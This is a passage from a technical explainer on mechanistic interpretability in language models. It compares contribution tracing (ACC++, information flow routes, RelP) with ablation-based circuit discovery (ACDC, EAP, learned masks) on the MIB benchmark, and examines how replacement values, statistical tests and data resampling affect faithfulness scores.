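ACC++ can also find redundant signals, as long as they are active. If two components each lowered the score of "John" by 4, removing one would still leave "Mary" with a weight of 0.98. ACC++ would then remove the other as well, so both would appear in the trace.

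The resulting circuits are much smaller than those from ACC. The table gives averages per prompt.

| Task | Model | Nodes (ACC) | Nodes (ACC++) | Edges (ACC) | Edges (ACC++) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | Gemma 2 2B | 688 | 87 | 7,086 | 215 |
| IOI | GPT-2 small | 205 | 85 | 639 | 154 |
| IOI | Pythia 160M | 123 | 76 | 354 | 147 |
| Greater-Than | GPT-2 small | 176 | 45 | 594 | 81 |

Franco and colleagues report that the ACC++ circuits overlap strongly with circuits found by patching, about as much as the larger ACC circuits did. Many of ACC's components were therefore probably unnecessary. Removing ACC++ signals also changed IOI performance much more than removing random signals did, even though it hardly altered the residual stream.

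The traces also show differences that a list of heads would not. In GPT-2 small, name mover 9.9 copies the right name whether that name comes first or second in the sentence, but receives quite different signals in the two cases. When the right name comes second, four heads mark it with a feature described as "second item in a parallel pair", and head 8.6 writes a matching feature at the last token. When the right name comes first, the signals represent more general features of the sentence structure. A language model wrote these descriptions, and Franco and colleagues treat them as suggestive. In a separate test, such descriptions distinguished relevant text from random text for 63% of signals in GPT-2 small and 31% in Gemma 2 2B.

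ACC++ tests what causes attention, one head at a time. A signal can be necessary for a head to attend to "Mary" and still make little difference to the answer if other heads respond to its removal. Kamath and colleagues suspect that this happened in their "Aunt Sally" experiment. When they held the attention patterns of all other heads fixed, they needed to change fewer than half as many heads to get the same result.

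The edges of an ACC++ trace also cover only queries and keys, so they do not show how the information that a head moves came to be at its source position. ACC++ does not trace the causes of a signal written by an MLP either. The gate at the start of this section is inside an MLP neuron, so ACC++ could identify the MLP as the source of a signal but would not show that the signal depended on g.

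## How does tracing score against circuit discovery by ablation?

To test how often the failures described so far change which components a trace finds, researchers rank a model's connections by several methods, build circuits from each ranking, and measure how well the circuits reproduce the model's behaviour. Ferrando and Voita's information flow routes have mostly scored poorly on this test, perhaps partly because it measures something other than what a trace describes. At least one other contribution-based rule does about as well as the patching-based methods.

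### The competing methods

ACDC, the patching algorithm mentioned earlier, starts with the whole model and removes connections. *CircuitKIT*, a software toolkit for circuit discovery, describes it as a greedy search (*CircuitKIT* (2026) also includes several of its rivals). The procedure is:

1. Measure how well the full model does the task.
2. Working back from the output, switch one connection to the value it carries on the counterfactual prompt.
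3. If performance stays within a set tolerance, leave the connection switched. Otherwise, restore it.
4. Repeat for every connection. The circuit consists of those that were restored.

ACDC is also greedy, but it tests each removal with all earlier removals still in place. This takes at least one model run per connection. The result also depends on the order of the search, as in the OR arrangements described earlier.

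Edge attribution patching (EAP) applies attribution patching to connections, so it can estimate all their effects at once. The score of the connection from component u to component v is

score(u → v) = (a_u − a′_u) · ∂m/∂a_v

where a_u and a′_u are the outputs of u on the normal and counterfactual prompts, a_v is the input to v, and m is the logit difference. The researcher then builds a circuit from the connections with the highest scores.

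EAP uses the slope at a single point, which can be misleading. Suppose y equals x up to a ceiling of 5, and the counterfactual prompt lowers x from 7 to 0. The true effect is 5, but EAP gives 0 because the slope at 7 is zero. EAP with integrated gradients (EAP-IG) averages the slope over several points between the two prompts. With five points at 7, 5.6, 4.2, 2.8 and 1.4, the slope is 0 at the first two and 1 at the other three, so the average is 0.6 and the estimate is 7 × 0.6 = 4.2. One version, EAP-IG-inputs, moves the token embeddings gradually from one prompt to the other and recomputes everything else. Another, EAP-IG-activations, moves the activations of one layer at a time, which takes more runs.

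A learned mask gives each connection a number between 0 and 1 that sets the mix of its normal and counterfactual values. Training adjusts all these numbers together to keep the model's predictions intact while using few connections. Because many connections are partly patched at once, training can account for interactions between them. *Matryoshka attribution* (Arora, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) introduced a version called MAttr that draws a random circuit size at each training step, so a single training run produces one ranking of connections for circuits of every size.

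### Two scores for a ranking

Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, created the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark to compare such methods. It covers four models and four tasks: IOI, two-digit arithmetic, simple multiple-choice questions (MCQA) and school science questions (ARC). From each ranking, the researchers build circuits of ten sizes, from 0.1% to 100% of the model's connections. They patch everything outside the circuit and calculate its faithfulness, f, using the fraction defined earlier, in which 1 means that the circuit matches the full model. Two scores summarise the resulting curve, with k as the fraction of connections kept:

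- **Circuit performance ratio (CPR)** is the area under the curve, ∫₀¹ f(k) dk. Higher is better.
- **Circuit-model distance (CMD)** is the area between the curve and 1, ∫₀¹ |1 − f(k)| dk. Zero is best.

The scores differ when a circuit overshoots, meaning it favors the right answer more strongly than the full model does. This happens when the circuit leaves out components that reduce support for the right answer, such as the one that subtracts 9u in the earlier example.

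Here are three imaginary rankings, each measured at four sizes. To calculate the areas, we join the points for f with straight lines, and do the same for |1 − f|.

| Ranking | f at 0% | f at 20% | f at 50% | f at 100% | CPR | CMD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matches the model early | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| Overshoots | 0 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1.55 | 0.75 |
| Recovers nothing until the end | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.75 |

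The overshooting ranking has the best CPR, but its CMD is no better than the CMD of a ranking that recovers nothing until the circuit includes the whole model. Mueller and colleagues recommend CPR for finding components that help with a task and CMD for explaining the whole behaviour, including the components that hurt performance. CMD is therefore the more relevant score for a trace presented as the explanation of an output.

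Overshoot can determine which method tops the leaderboard. MAttr's average CPR there was 5.6, against 1.95 for the next method. But when Vaidyanathan and colleagues evaluated MAttr's released circuits on twelve combinations of model and task in *Slaying the Hydra*, the values of 1 − CMD added up to only 1.0. That is an average CMD of about 0.92, worse than a random ranking typically gets. Their own method, which learns which sets of components do the most damage when patched together, totalled 9.1, an average CMD of about 0.24. MAttr's overshoot is not surprising, because its training maximised the logit difference.

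Both scores also depend mostly on circuits too large for anyone to read, because sizes above 10% of the connections make up 90% of the area. In one example from Vaidyanathan and colleagues, a ranking recovered nothing until the circuit reached about 1% of the model, and then it overshot. It still scored slightly better on both CPR and CMD than a ranking that worked from the smallest sizes onwards.

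### Information flow routes on the benchmark

To adapt information flow routes to this format, Mueller and colleagues applied the closeness rule to the connections between components. They built the circuit by starting from the logits and repeatedly adding the highest-scoring connection into any component already included. They could not simply take the highest scores overall, because the rule compares only connections into the same component. The benchmark requires one ranking per task, so this version loses the original method's separate traces for individual prompts and tokens.

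The first three columns of scores are CMD, and the last is the CPR of information flow routes.

| Task | Model | Information flow routes | Random ranking | EAP-IG-inputs | CPR of information flow routes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | GPT-2 small | 0.42 | 0.75 | 0.03 | 0.58 |
| IOI | Qwen 2.5 0.5B | 0.69 | 0.72 | 0.02 | 0.31 |
| IOI | Gemma 2 2B | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.04 | 0.25 |
| IOI | Llama 3.1 8B | 0.83 | 0.74 | 0.01 | 0.09 |
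| Arithmetic | Llama 3.1 8B | 0.22 | 0.75 | 0.00 | 0.89 |
| MCQA | Qwen 2.5 0.5B | 0.60 | 0.73 | 0.08 | 0.40 |
| MCQA | Gemma 2 2B | 0.62 | 0.68 | 0.06 | 0.38 |
| MCQA | Llama 3.1 8B | 0.48 | 0.74 | 0.14 | 0.52 |
| ARC (easy) | Gemma 2 2B | 0.66 | 0.68 | 0.04 | 0.34 |
| ARC (easy) | Llama 3.1 8B | 0.64 | 0.74 | 0.11 | 0.36 |
| ARC (challenge) | Llama 3.1 8B | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.22 | 0.24 |

Information flow routes beat random rankings in eight of the eleven cases, but often by a small margin. Their average CMD is 0.61, compared with 0.72 for random rankings and 0.07 for EAP-IG-inputs.

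The Llama result on IOI may be even worse than the table suggests. For any one set of circuits, CPR and CMD add up to about 1 if there is no overshoot, and to more than 1 if there is. The two published scores, 0.83 and 0.09, add up to only 0.92, so they cannot describe the same circuits. On the benchmark's private test set, the scores are 0.89 and 0.11, which do add up to 1. (The private set is kinder to the method on ARC challenge questions, where its CMD is 0.53.)

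A CPR this low also means that some of the circuits had negative faithfulness, that is, they favoured the wrong name more than the model does with every connection patched. A ranking that recovers nothing until the end still gets about 0.25, because the last circuit is always the full model.

In *Exploring Ensemble Strategies for Circuit Localization Methods*, Mondorf, Wang and colleagues (2025) also tested information flow routes, as one of several methods whose scores they wanted to combine. The method performed clearly worse than EAP-IG-inputs, so they left it out.

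### A model with a known circuit

The method looks much better on a small six-layer transformer, with four heads per layer, that Mueller and colleagues trained to do IOI with a simplified version of the published circuit. They know which connections are right, so they can score a ranking of connections by AUROC (the same measure as the AUC that Gong and colleagues used for backup heads). Information flow routes and EAP-IG-inputs both scored 0.71.

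A ranking can have a high AUROC and still produce useless circuits, which helps explain the apparent contradiction. Suppose a model has 100 connections, ten of which form a chain that carries the whole behaviour. A ranking puts nine of them at the top and the tenth at the bottom. Its AUROC is 0.90, but its circuits recover none of the behaviour until they contain all 100 connections, so its CMD is about 0.75. Conversely, a ranking that misses many weak connections can have a poor AUROC and a good CMD.

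The two tests also use different models, and the published results include no CMD for the small one. The small model's training may have left it with fewer of the general-purpose components that fill traces of ordinary language models. A score of 0.71 is also not especially good on this test, where EAP-IG-activations reached 0.81 and plain EAP reached 0.73. Random scores got 0.44 instead of the expected 0.5, so differences of a few hundredths probably mean little.

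The strangest result was exact patching's AUROC of only 0.28. For this method, the researchers switched each connection separately and measured the effect.

### Rankings by exact effects can fail too

Exact patching was also inconsistent on the main benchmark. On IOI, its CMD was 0.02 in GPT-2 small but 0.49 in Qwen 2.5, where EAP-IG-inputs got 0.02. Mueller and colleagues used fewer examples for exact patching because it is slow, which may explain some of the inconsistency. They also point out that it measures each connection alone, so it may poorly predict the effect of patching many together.

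A study of symbolic regression shows the same problem more clearly. In this task, a model reads data points and writes a formula that fits them. In *Explaining the Explainer*, van Breda and Acar (2026) looked for the components that make a symbolic regression transformer produce particular operators, such as sine. Their search method generates many whole circuits, tests each one by patching everything outside it, and gradually narrows to small circuits that still work. For sine, it found a circuit of 57 components, including attention heads and MLPs, that always kept the right operator among the model's top three choices.

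Van Breda and Acar compared this with what they call direct logit attribution. The name usually refers to projecting a component's output onto the answer, but they patched out each component and measured the change in the logit, which is a removal effect. They then patched the whole model and restored components in order of that effect. Restoring the first 50 brought no improvement, and a faithful circuit needed nearly all the components.

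The experiment is therefore evidence against ranking components by their single removal effects, not against tracing contributions. The result makes sense if many components form AND arrangements, where restoring one does nothing while the others are still patched. An ACDC-like search, which removed components one after another, also gave larger circuits than the search over whole circuits, and two of its circuits failed on new equations.

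The BlackboxNLP 2025 shared task, a competition based on MIB, produced several improvements to the patching methods. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) describes eight methods from three teams. Mondorf and colleagues averaged the scores of three EAP variants and a learned mask. Over three combinations of model and task, the average CPR rose from 1.59 with EAP-IG-inputs to 1.83 with their method, while CMD stayed at about 0.03.

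Nikankin and colleagues noticed that a connection's score can be positive on some examples and negative on others. They recalculated the scores on random resamples of the data and discarded connections whose sign was unstable. They also chose a fixed share of each circuit from the connections with the highest positive scores and the rest by absolute value. Combined with the optimal search described earlier, these changes matched or slightly beat EAP-IG-inputs in most of the cases the team submitted. The combined method did badly on multiple-choice questions in Llama, with a CMD of 0.45.

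The third team's method comes closest to testing pathways. It intervenes on one complete path from the input to the output without disturbing other paths that share some of its connections. On IOI, it did very well in GPT-2 small, with a CMD of 0.02 and a CPR of 2.24, but much worse in Qwen 2.5, with scores of 0.57 and 0.35. Measuring each path's effect exactly was evidently not enough to find a good set of paths.

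### Does the benchmark measure what a trace describes?

A trace of a single prompt is meant to include everything that contributed to the prediction. In MIB, a circuit gains faithfulness only from connections that carry different values on two prompts, so much of what a trace correctly reports may not improve its faithfulness score.

For IOI, the counterfactual prompt replaces the second "John" with a new name, such as "Bob", and leaves the rest unchanged. The activations at each token depend only on that token and earlier ones, so those before the changed name are the same on both prompts, and patching them has no effect. They include the outputs of the previous-token heads just after the first "John", although Wang and colleagues count these heads as part of the circuit. Connections that make the model more likely to predict a name, without favouring either one, also add nothing to the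 score.

The arithmetic result fits this explanation. The counterfactual prompt in the arithmetic task contains two different random numbers, so most of what the model computes about the sum changes. The components that contributed should then overlap more with those that made the difference. Information flow routes do best on arithmetic, with a CMD of 0.22, but this is only one task in one model.

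The choice of prompts cannot fully explain these scores. A connection that carries the same value on both prompts wastes space in a circuit but does no harm, so it should leave faithfulness near zero, not make it negative. The IOI contrast is also the same for all four models, yet the CMD of information flow routes is 0.42 in GPT-2 small and at least 0.69 in the others. Cancellation may partly explain this difference. Patrawala and colleagues found that neighbouring layers tend to cancel each other's contributions in Llama 3, Gemma and Qwen2 but not in GPT-2, and the closeness rule handles cancelling terms badly. With only four models, though, many other differences could produce the same pattern.

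Subtracting a trace of the counterfactual prompt from a trace of the normal prompt is similar to how Ferrando and Voita removed general-purpose heads from their IOI results, but subtracting importance scores can also remove the connections that matter. Suppose one component writes (3, 0) on the normal prompt and (0, 3) on the counterfactual, while the others together write (1, 1) on both. By the closeness rule, the first component has an importance of 0.6 on each prompt, so the difference is zero, even though this component causes the entire change in the sum from (4, 1) to (1, 4).

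Subtracting the vectors before scoring them would solve this. The component's output and the sum both change by (3, −3), so the component gets an importance of 1. Neither the MIB paper nor the reports on the shared task give a score for either kind of subtraction, so these results don't show how much of the gap subtraction would close.

The results for EAP suggest that a matched prompt is not essential. Mueller and colleagues also ran EAP using each component's average output instead of its output on the counterfactual prompt. On IOI, the CMD rose from 0.03 to 0.29 in GPT-2 small but only from 0.01 to 0.04 in Llama. If information flow routes failed in Llama mainly because they lack a matched prompt, this version of EAP should have done much worse in Llama than it did. It still had two advantages over information flow routes, since it subtracts a baseline and scores connections by their influence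 on the logit difference.

### A contribution rule that competes

RelP shares those advantages and is still a rule for contributions. Arora and colleagues used it to find their small neuron circuits. It works as follows:

1. Run the model on both prompts and save the activations.
2. On the normal prompt, hold constant the attention weights, the normalisation factors and the factor by which each neuron's activation function scales its input.
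3. Calculate the slope of the logit difference with respect to each component in this simplified model.
4. Multiply the slope by the difference between the component's activations on the two prompts.

With these factors held constant, the slope adds up the signed contributions along all the remaining paths to the output. RelP needs one correction because the MLPs in Llama multiply two numbers that both depend on the input. If the numbers are 2 and 3, the product is 6, and multiplying either number by the product's slope with respect to it also gives 6. The two credits would add up to 12, so RelP halves each to 3.

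On MIB's five tasks for Llama 3.1, RelP had an average CMD of 0.08, the same as plain EAP and slightly better than EAP-IG-inputs, at 0.10. Information flow routes averaged 0.59. RelP had the best score on the ARC challenge questions (0.15, against 0.18 for EAP) but did slightly worse than EAP on the easy ones (0.15 against 0.11). Arora and colleagues reported only RelP's best-performing variant, so its scores may be slightly inflated.

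RelP's CMD of 0.01 on IOI is hard to reconcile with fixed attention weights. The tokens "Mary" and the first "John" have the same activations on both prompts, so the model's preference for "Mary" depends heavily on where its heads attend. A rule that holds all attention weights constant assigns no attribution to the connections that determine where the heads attend, and a circuit without those connections should fail. Arora and colleagues may therefore have reported a variant that treats attention differently on this benchmark.

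They also tested a version of RelP without a counterfactual prompt, which multiplies the slope by the activation itself. On subject-verb agreement, it found better neuron circuits than integrated gradients did under the same restriction. This is some evidence that a contribution rule can work from single prompts if it starts from the right output and follows every path. Testing this version on MIB would give a more direct comparison with information flow routes.

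Other results are consistent with this. *Circuit Fingerprints* (2026), which computes scores from the geometry of answer tokens, reports CPR and CMD comparable to those of EAP and EAP-IG on three tasks. Arora, Acharya and colleagues tested AttnLRP, a version of layer-wise relevance propagation for transformers, and found that it ranked components much as MAttr and exact patching did. The weaker gradient methods' rankings differed from MAttr's mainly for MLPs, and much less for attention heads. Information flow routes tend to score MLPs higher than single heads, so some of their errors may also be in how they score MLPs.

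## Can the ablation tests themselves mislead?

A low benchmark score is evidence against a trace only if the ablation test behind it is sound. Ablating everything outside a circuit puts the model into a state it might never reach by itself. The remaining components may then produce the right output in a different way from the intact model, or fail because the replacement values are unlike their usual inputs.

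### Pathways made of inactive neurons

Khakzar, Baselizadeh and colleagues (2021), in *Neural Response Interpretation through the Lens of Critical Pathways*, gave an early example of a circuit that works differently from the intact network. Earlier researchers had looked for the pathway behind an image classification by pruning. They searched for a small set of neurons that still gives the original output after they set all the others to zero. Khakzar and colleagues designed a pruning algorithm to find sets that meet this goal but have little to do with the image:

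1. Score every neuron by the absolute value of its activation times the slope of the output, which estimates the effect of setting it to zero.
2. Set the neuron with the smallest non-zero score to zero.
3. Run the network again, and repeat steps 1 and 2 until only the chosen number of neurons is left.

An inactive neuron has a score of zero, so ordinary pruning would remove it first. This algorithm skips it, and removing other neurons may then switch it on.

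The earlier network with a dormant backup shows the problem. In that network, b = ReLU(1 − a), y = a + b and a = 1. Only a has a non-zero score, so the algorithm removes it. This raises b from 0 to 1 and keeps y at 1. The resulting pathway, b alone, is perfectly faithful, but b contributed nothing in the normal run. A greedy trace would have correctly kept a.

Khakzar and colleagues ran the algorithm on VGG-16 with 1,000 ImageNet images and kept 10% of the neurons. About 69% of the kept neurons had been inactive on the original image, so preserving the output is not enough to identify the original pathway. The 69% figure does not measure how often ordinary pruning goes wrong, because they built the algorithm to fail. An existing method that learns a gate for each neuron did much better. About 8% of the neurons it kept had been inactive when all the gates started open, and the share was higher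 when the gates started at random values.

Khakzar and colleagues recommended selecting neurons by contribution instead, using either the score from step 1 or a version based on integrated gradients. Both scores are zero for an inactive neuron, so these pathways are guaranteed to pass the test, and the criterion partly favours the method they proposed. The criterion also assumes a baseline of zero. In the double-prevention network, the suppressor q is inactive, but switching it on would turn off the output, so a pathway without q leaves out something the output depends on.

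In another, less circular check, they generated images that maximise the output when the network can use only the chosen neurons. For a photo of figs, the pathways chosen by contribution produced recognisable figs, while most of the pruned pathways produced images closer to noise.

### Choosing a replacement value

Replacement values other than zero can mislead too. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) lists six choices that define an ablation test, such as whether to cut whole components or single connections and which values to substitute. It compares seven earlier studies, no two of which made the same choices.

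Wang and colleagues had reported that their IOI circuit kept 87% of the full model's logit difference. Miller and colleagues examined how this score depends on the details of the test:

| Change to the test | Effect on the score |
|---|---|
| Cut single connections instead of whole heads | Higher, in one version with a median well over 100% |
| Use values from one other prompt instead of an average | Lower |
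| Ablate at every token position instead of only those the circuit specifies | Lower |
| Average the replacement values over more prompts | Higher |
| Use only prompts in which the right name comes second | Higher |
| Calculate a percentage for each prompt and then average | Higher |

The last change can matter a lot. Suppose the full model has logit differences of 4 and 0.5 on two prompts, and the circuit has 3 and 1.5. Both average 2.25, so the circuit scores 100% when the score is the ratio of the averages. Scoring each prompt separately gives 75% and 300%, which average 187.5%.

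Scores for single prompts varied widely, and a few were in the tens of thousands of percent. Scores can be this extreme when the full model's logit difference is close to zero. The circuit therefore matches the model on average but not on many individual prompts, which is a problem for anyone using it to judge the trace of a single prompt.

The replacement value can even change which circuit is correct. One compiled Tracr model outputs the share of tokens so far that are the letter x. To do this, one of its attention heads needs each token's position. The positions are the same for every input of a given length, so replacing this information with the value from another input (counterfactual patching) changes nothing, while replacing it with zero (zero ablation) breaks the model. The connection that carries it therefore belongs to the circuit under zero ablation but not under counterfactual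 patching.

Earlier researchers tested three search methods that use counterfactual values against a circuit defined by zero ablation, and all three appeared to make mistakes. Miller and colleagues adapted two of the methods to score connections and tested all three against the circuit defined by counterfactual values instead. All three recovered it perfectly. A greedy trace measures contributions from zero, so it could score lower on a benchmark based on counterfactual values for including a connection that matters relative to zero but not relative to those values.

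### Optimal ablation

Li and Janson, in *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024), distinguish two ways a replacement value can cause damage. It can delete information that later components need, or it can give them false or inconsistent information ("spoofing"). Only the damage from deletion reflects the ablated component's importance.

Suppose a component's activation is 1 on half of the prompts and −1 on the other half. The output equals this activation, and the loss is the squared change in the output. Replacing the activation with its value from a random prompt leaves the output unchanged half the time and changes it by 2 the other half, so the average loss is (0 + 4) / 2 = 2. Replacing it with 0 always changes the output by 1, so the loss is 1. Neither replacement contains any information about the current prompt, so half of the loss from random replacement comes from spoofing.

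Optimal ablation replaces the activation with the constant that gives the lowest average loss, which researchers find by gradient descent. No other replacement that is independent of the prompt can give a lower average loss. If the replacement is random, its expected loss is an average of the losses from different constants, so it cannot be lower than the loss from the best constant.

Li and Janson compared replacement values for the attention heads and MLPs of GPT-2 small on IOI. The middle column gives the loss under optimal ablation as a share of the loss with each replacement value.

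| Replacement | Share for the median component | Rank correlation with counterfactual patching |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 11.1% | 0.590 |
| Mean | 33.0% | 0.825 |
| Value from a random prompt | 17.7% | 0.828 |
| Optimal constant | 100% | 0.907 |
| Counterfactual prompt | 88.9% | 1 |

For a typical component, about 90% of the damage from zero ablation was avoidable. Zero ablation also ranked the components quite differently from counterfactual patching, so a trace that doesn't match a zero-ablation ranking may still match a better one.

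The replacement value also affects how well whole circuits score. The best circuits with 1,000 connections had 32% less loss under optimal ablation than under counterfactual patching, 62% less than under mean ablation and 88% less than with values from random prompts. Under these three older methods, Li and Janson found circuits that were smaller than the published IOI circuit and had 84–85% less loss. Under optimal ablation, the best circuit of the same size had only 29% less loss than the published one.

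Li and Janson take this as support for their method, because researchers had chosen the published circuit with a detailed understanding of the model. That argument works only if the published circuit is nearly right. Fitting the constants to the task could also make a circuit look better than it is. On Greater-Than, a constant could favour late years on every prompt, which would often be correct, although a constant cannot distinguish "Mary" from "John". Optimal ablation also does not reveal redundancy. In the network y = min(1, a + b), with both inputs at 1, replacing a with the best constant still leaves the output at 1.

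### Statistical tests of published circuits

Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, turned the usual criteria for circuits into statistical tests. Their three strictest tests work as follows:

- A circuit passes the equivalence test if it and the full model are about equally likely to score higher on a random prompt.
- It passes the independence test if, once it is gone, the rest of the model's scores show no detectable relation to the full model's scores.
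- It passes the minimality test if none of its connections proves as dispensable as those on random paths added to the circuit.

| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two compiled Tracr programs | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Continuing repeated text, in a small model | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Completing Python documentation, in a small model | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| IOI | Fail | Fail | Fail |
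| Greater-Than | Fail | Fail | Fail |

Failing the equivalence test is not necessarily serious, because the test counts how often the circuit scores higher than the model and ignores by how much. A circuit that scores 0.01 below the model on every prompt fails, while one that scores 3 too high on half the prompts and 3 too low on the rest passes. Passing can also be too easy, because the equivalence and independence tests only require that no difference or relation be detected. Shi and colleagues did not measure how often the tests miss a real one.

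In the minimality tests, Shi and colleagues could remove about 20% of the connections in the IOI circuit and 50% of those in the Greater-Than circuit with little loss of faithfulness. A trace that omits some of these connections has therefore not necessarily missed anything important. Both published circuits were still more faithful than random circuits with 90% of the model's connections.

Removing a circuit was a less reliable test. For both tasks, switching every connection in the model to its counterfactual value did less damage than switching only the circuit's connections. This matches what Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues found for the IOI heads, but the effect disappeared when Shi and colleagues used zero ablation. The damage from removing a circuit is therefore a poor measure of how much of the behaviour the circuit accounts for.

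### Circuits change with the data

Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, measured how much circuits vary when researchers repeat the search. In GPT-2 small, the standard deviation of a single connection's exact effect across prompts was often about half the mean effect. When they estimated the effect with EAP, a gradient-based method, the standard deviation often exceeded the mean.

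Averaging over many prompts reduces this variation. If the prompts are independent, the standard error of an average over n prompts is the standard deviation divided by √n. With 100 prompts, the standard error is 5% of the mean for the exact effects, and 10% if the standard deviation equals the mean. The strongest connections should then stay near the top, but many near the cut-off could move in or out of the circuit.

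To test whole circuits, Méloux and colleagues resampled the original dataset 100 times, with replacement, and searched for a circuit in each new dataset. They compared circuits by the Jaccard index, which is the number of connections two circuits share divided by the number found in at least one of them. The index averaged 0.561 across three models and three tasks. At that value, two circuits of 100 connections each would share about 72.

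Newly generated datasets gave a higher average, 0.790. Resampling is supposed to imitate collecting new data, so this difference may mean that the resampling procedure accounts for some of the instability.

The choice of method sometimes mattered far more. On Greater-Than in an instruction-tuned version of Llama 3.2 1B, changing both how scores were combined across prompts and the replacement value reduced the overlap to 0.086. The two circuits had 10 and 28 connections and shared three. On IOI, two estimators produced circuits of six and nine connections that shared one, an overlap of 0.071.

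The two IOI circuits also matched the full model very poorly, giving a different answer on at least 69% of prompts, so the disagreement between them does not show that good circuits are equally unstable. The Greater-Than example is stronger evidence because its two circuits gave a different answer from the model on only about 20% of prompts.

### Different circuits can share a mechanism

If two searches return different circuits, the model may still be doing the same thing in both cases. Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, tested this with a copying task. The model sees five words, a target word, ten other words and then the first five again, and must produce the target. They drew the words from four bands, from rare to common in the training data, and added a mixed condition. They ran ACDC three times in each condition on five Pythia models with 70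 million to 1.4 billion parameters, which gave 75 circuits.

In the largest model, the average overlap was 0.385 between two circuits from the same word-frequency band and 0.366 between two from different bands. The gap was similarly small in the other models. Most of the variation therefore appeared even when word frequency stayed the same.

The different circuits performed almost identically. In the largest model, only 21–27% of connections appeared in all three searches within a band. Yet across the five models, circuits were 99.0–101.7% as accurate on data from another search in the same band as on data from their own search.

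Bayat Makou and colleagues then looked for connections that served only one kind of word. They added the connections found in only one condition to the core shared by all five. The other conditions improved 81–97% as much as the condition the connections came from. Connections shared by at least three conditions were enough to close at least 99% of the gap between the core and the full circuits, except in the smallest model, which was bad at the task.

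They also tested whether their methods could detect different mechanisms. They trained small transformers to copy a word from the prompt or recall one from a memorised table, depending on the first token. In six models, separate ablations confirmed that the two rules relied on different components. The overlap between circuits was 0.79 for the same rule and 0.21 for different rules, and connections specific to one rule gave no benefit on the other.

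Bayat Makou and colleagues attribute the differences between the copying circuits to redundancy. When several routes can do the same job, ACDC has to discard some of them, and small differences in the data can determine which ones it keeps. The same thing happens with an OR, such as y = min(1, a + b). When both inputs are active, a trace keeps both and ACDC keeps one, so their overlap is only 0.5 even though the trace is more complete.

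However, the study compared connections between whole components, and two circuits could use the same connections to carry different signals, as Franco and colleagues found for name mover 9.9 when the order of the names changed. The study also tested a simple task, copying. A smaller replication on subject-verb agreement again found that different circuits were largely interchangeable, but it did not repeat the tests of internal representations.

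The study also found that accuracy can depend heavily on whether researchers keep components or connections. In the largest model, the core shared by all five conditions had an accuracy of about 0.12 when the researchers kept just its own connections. When they kept every outgoing connection of the same components, accuracy rose to about 0.97. Finding the right heads, as Ferrando and Voita's traces largely did on IOI, is therefore weak evidence that a trace has found the right pathway.

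The ranking of search methods can change with circuit size. EAP-IG did very well on the MIB benchmark, whose scores depend mostly on circuits with more than 10% of a model's connections. ACDC's circuits in the largest Pythia model contained 2.8% of its connections. At that size, EAP-IG's circuits had an accuracy of 0.02 on the copying task, compared with 0.88 for ACDC's.

### Compiled models are an easier test

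Tracr models avoid some of these problems because their circuits are known, but 99 of the 129 that Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues examined had practically no interactions. In the other 30, the interaction was zero in nearly half the cases where patching a component changed the output. An interaction can arise only if an operation combines the patched variable with another that also differs between the two inputs, for example by comparing two counts.

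The perfect scores in Miller and colleagues' experiment and the clean passes in Shi and colleagues' tests both come from Tracr models. These results show that the methods and tests can work when the circuit is tidy, but they provide little evidence about networks with backups and gates.

### When a trace and an ablation disagree

Suppose a trace includes a head, but ablating the head changes nothing. The trace may have followed a term that another path cancels. The ablation may have missed the head's role because a backup component took over. Or both results may be correct, because the head contributed the same amount on the normal and counterfactual prompts and so could not affect the difference between them.

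The opposite disagreement, in which ablating a component does great damage but the trace omits it, is just as ambiguous. The trace may have omitted a gate, or the replacement value may itself have disrupted later components, in which case a different value would do less damage. A disagreement therefore shows that contribution and measured effect differ for that component, but not which method is at fault. Agreement is not conclusive either, because a trace and a single ablation can both miss the same dormant backup.

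These problems with the tests do not explain every failure. On IOI in Llama 3.1 8B, information flow routes failed a test that EAP-IG-inputs passed almost perfectly, so the test must have been possible to pass with the replacement values used. The result is good evidence that the traced connections were not enough to make the model prefer "Mary" to "John", although they may still have contributed to the prediction in the normal run.

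## Which checks repair a greedy trace, and what do they cost?

To learn for certain how a network's components work together, a researcher would have to remove every possible set of them, which is infeasible even for a small model. For each pair of normal and counterfactual prompts, removing GPT-2 small's 144 attention heads one at a time takes 144 runs, removing them two at a time takes 144 × 143 / 2 = 10,296, and three at a time takes 487,344. Testing every subset of heads would take 2¹⁴⁴ runs, or about 2 × 10⁴³. Removing the model's 36,864 MLP neurons two at a time would add another 679 million runs.

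Removing components one at a time would be enough if their effects added up. Yan, Wei and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Multi-component Causal Tracing in Large Language Models* by comparing the joint effect of two attention heads with the sum of their separate effects, using heads from three layers of GPT-2 small. The joint effect was larger than the sum for some pairs and smaller for others.

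Researchers have therefore tried to use less computation to check which components matter. They have made estimates for single components more accurate, learned which sets of components are worth testing, and proved properties of circuits in very small networks.

### Correcting the estimate for one component

Attribution patching assumes that the output changes along a straight line. If patching changes a component's activation from a to a + δ, the output changes by

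Y(a + δ) − Y(a) = g · δ + ½ δᵀHδ + remainder

where g is the slope of the output at a and H is the matrix of second derivatives with respect to the component's activation. Attribution patching keeps only the first term. According to Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, the second term usually makes up most of the error.

This curvature comes mainly from how the rest of the network responds, so it is hard to estimate from the component's own activation function. Zhang and Wang found that the curvature through the whole network was 2 to 66 times the local curvature, with almost no correlation between the two. A correction based on local curvature gave errors above 750%, which is worse than no correction.

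The matrix H is far too large to compute in full, but a second backward pass gives the single number δᵀHδ. Zhang and Wang add half of this number to the estimate. They also use it to calculate a reliability score:

R = |½ δᵀHδ| / |g · δ|

Despite the name, a high score means the estimate is unreliable. At a score of 1, the missing term is as large as the estimate.

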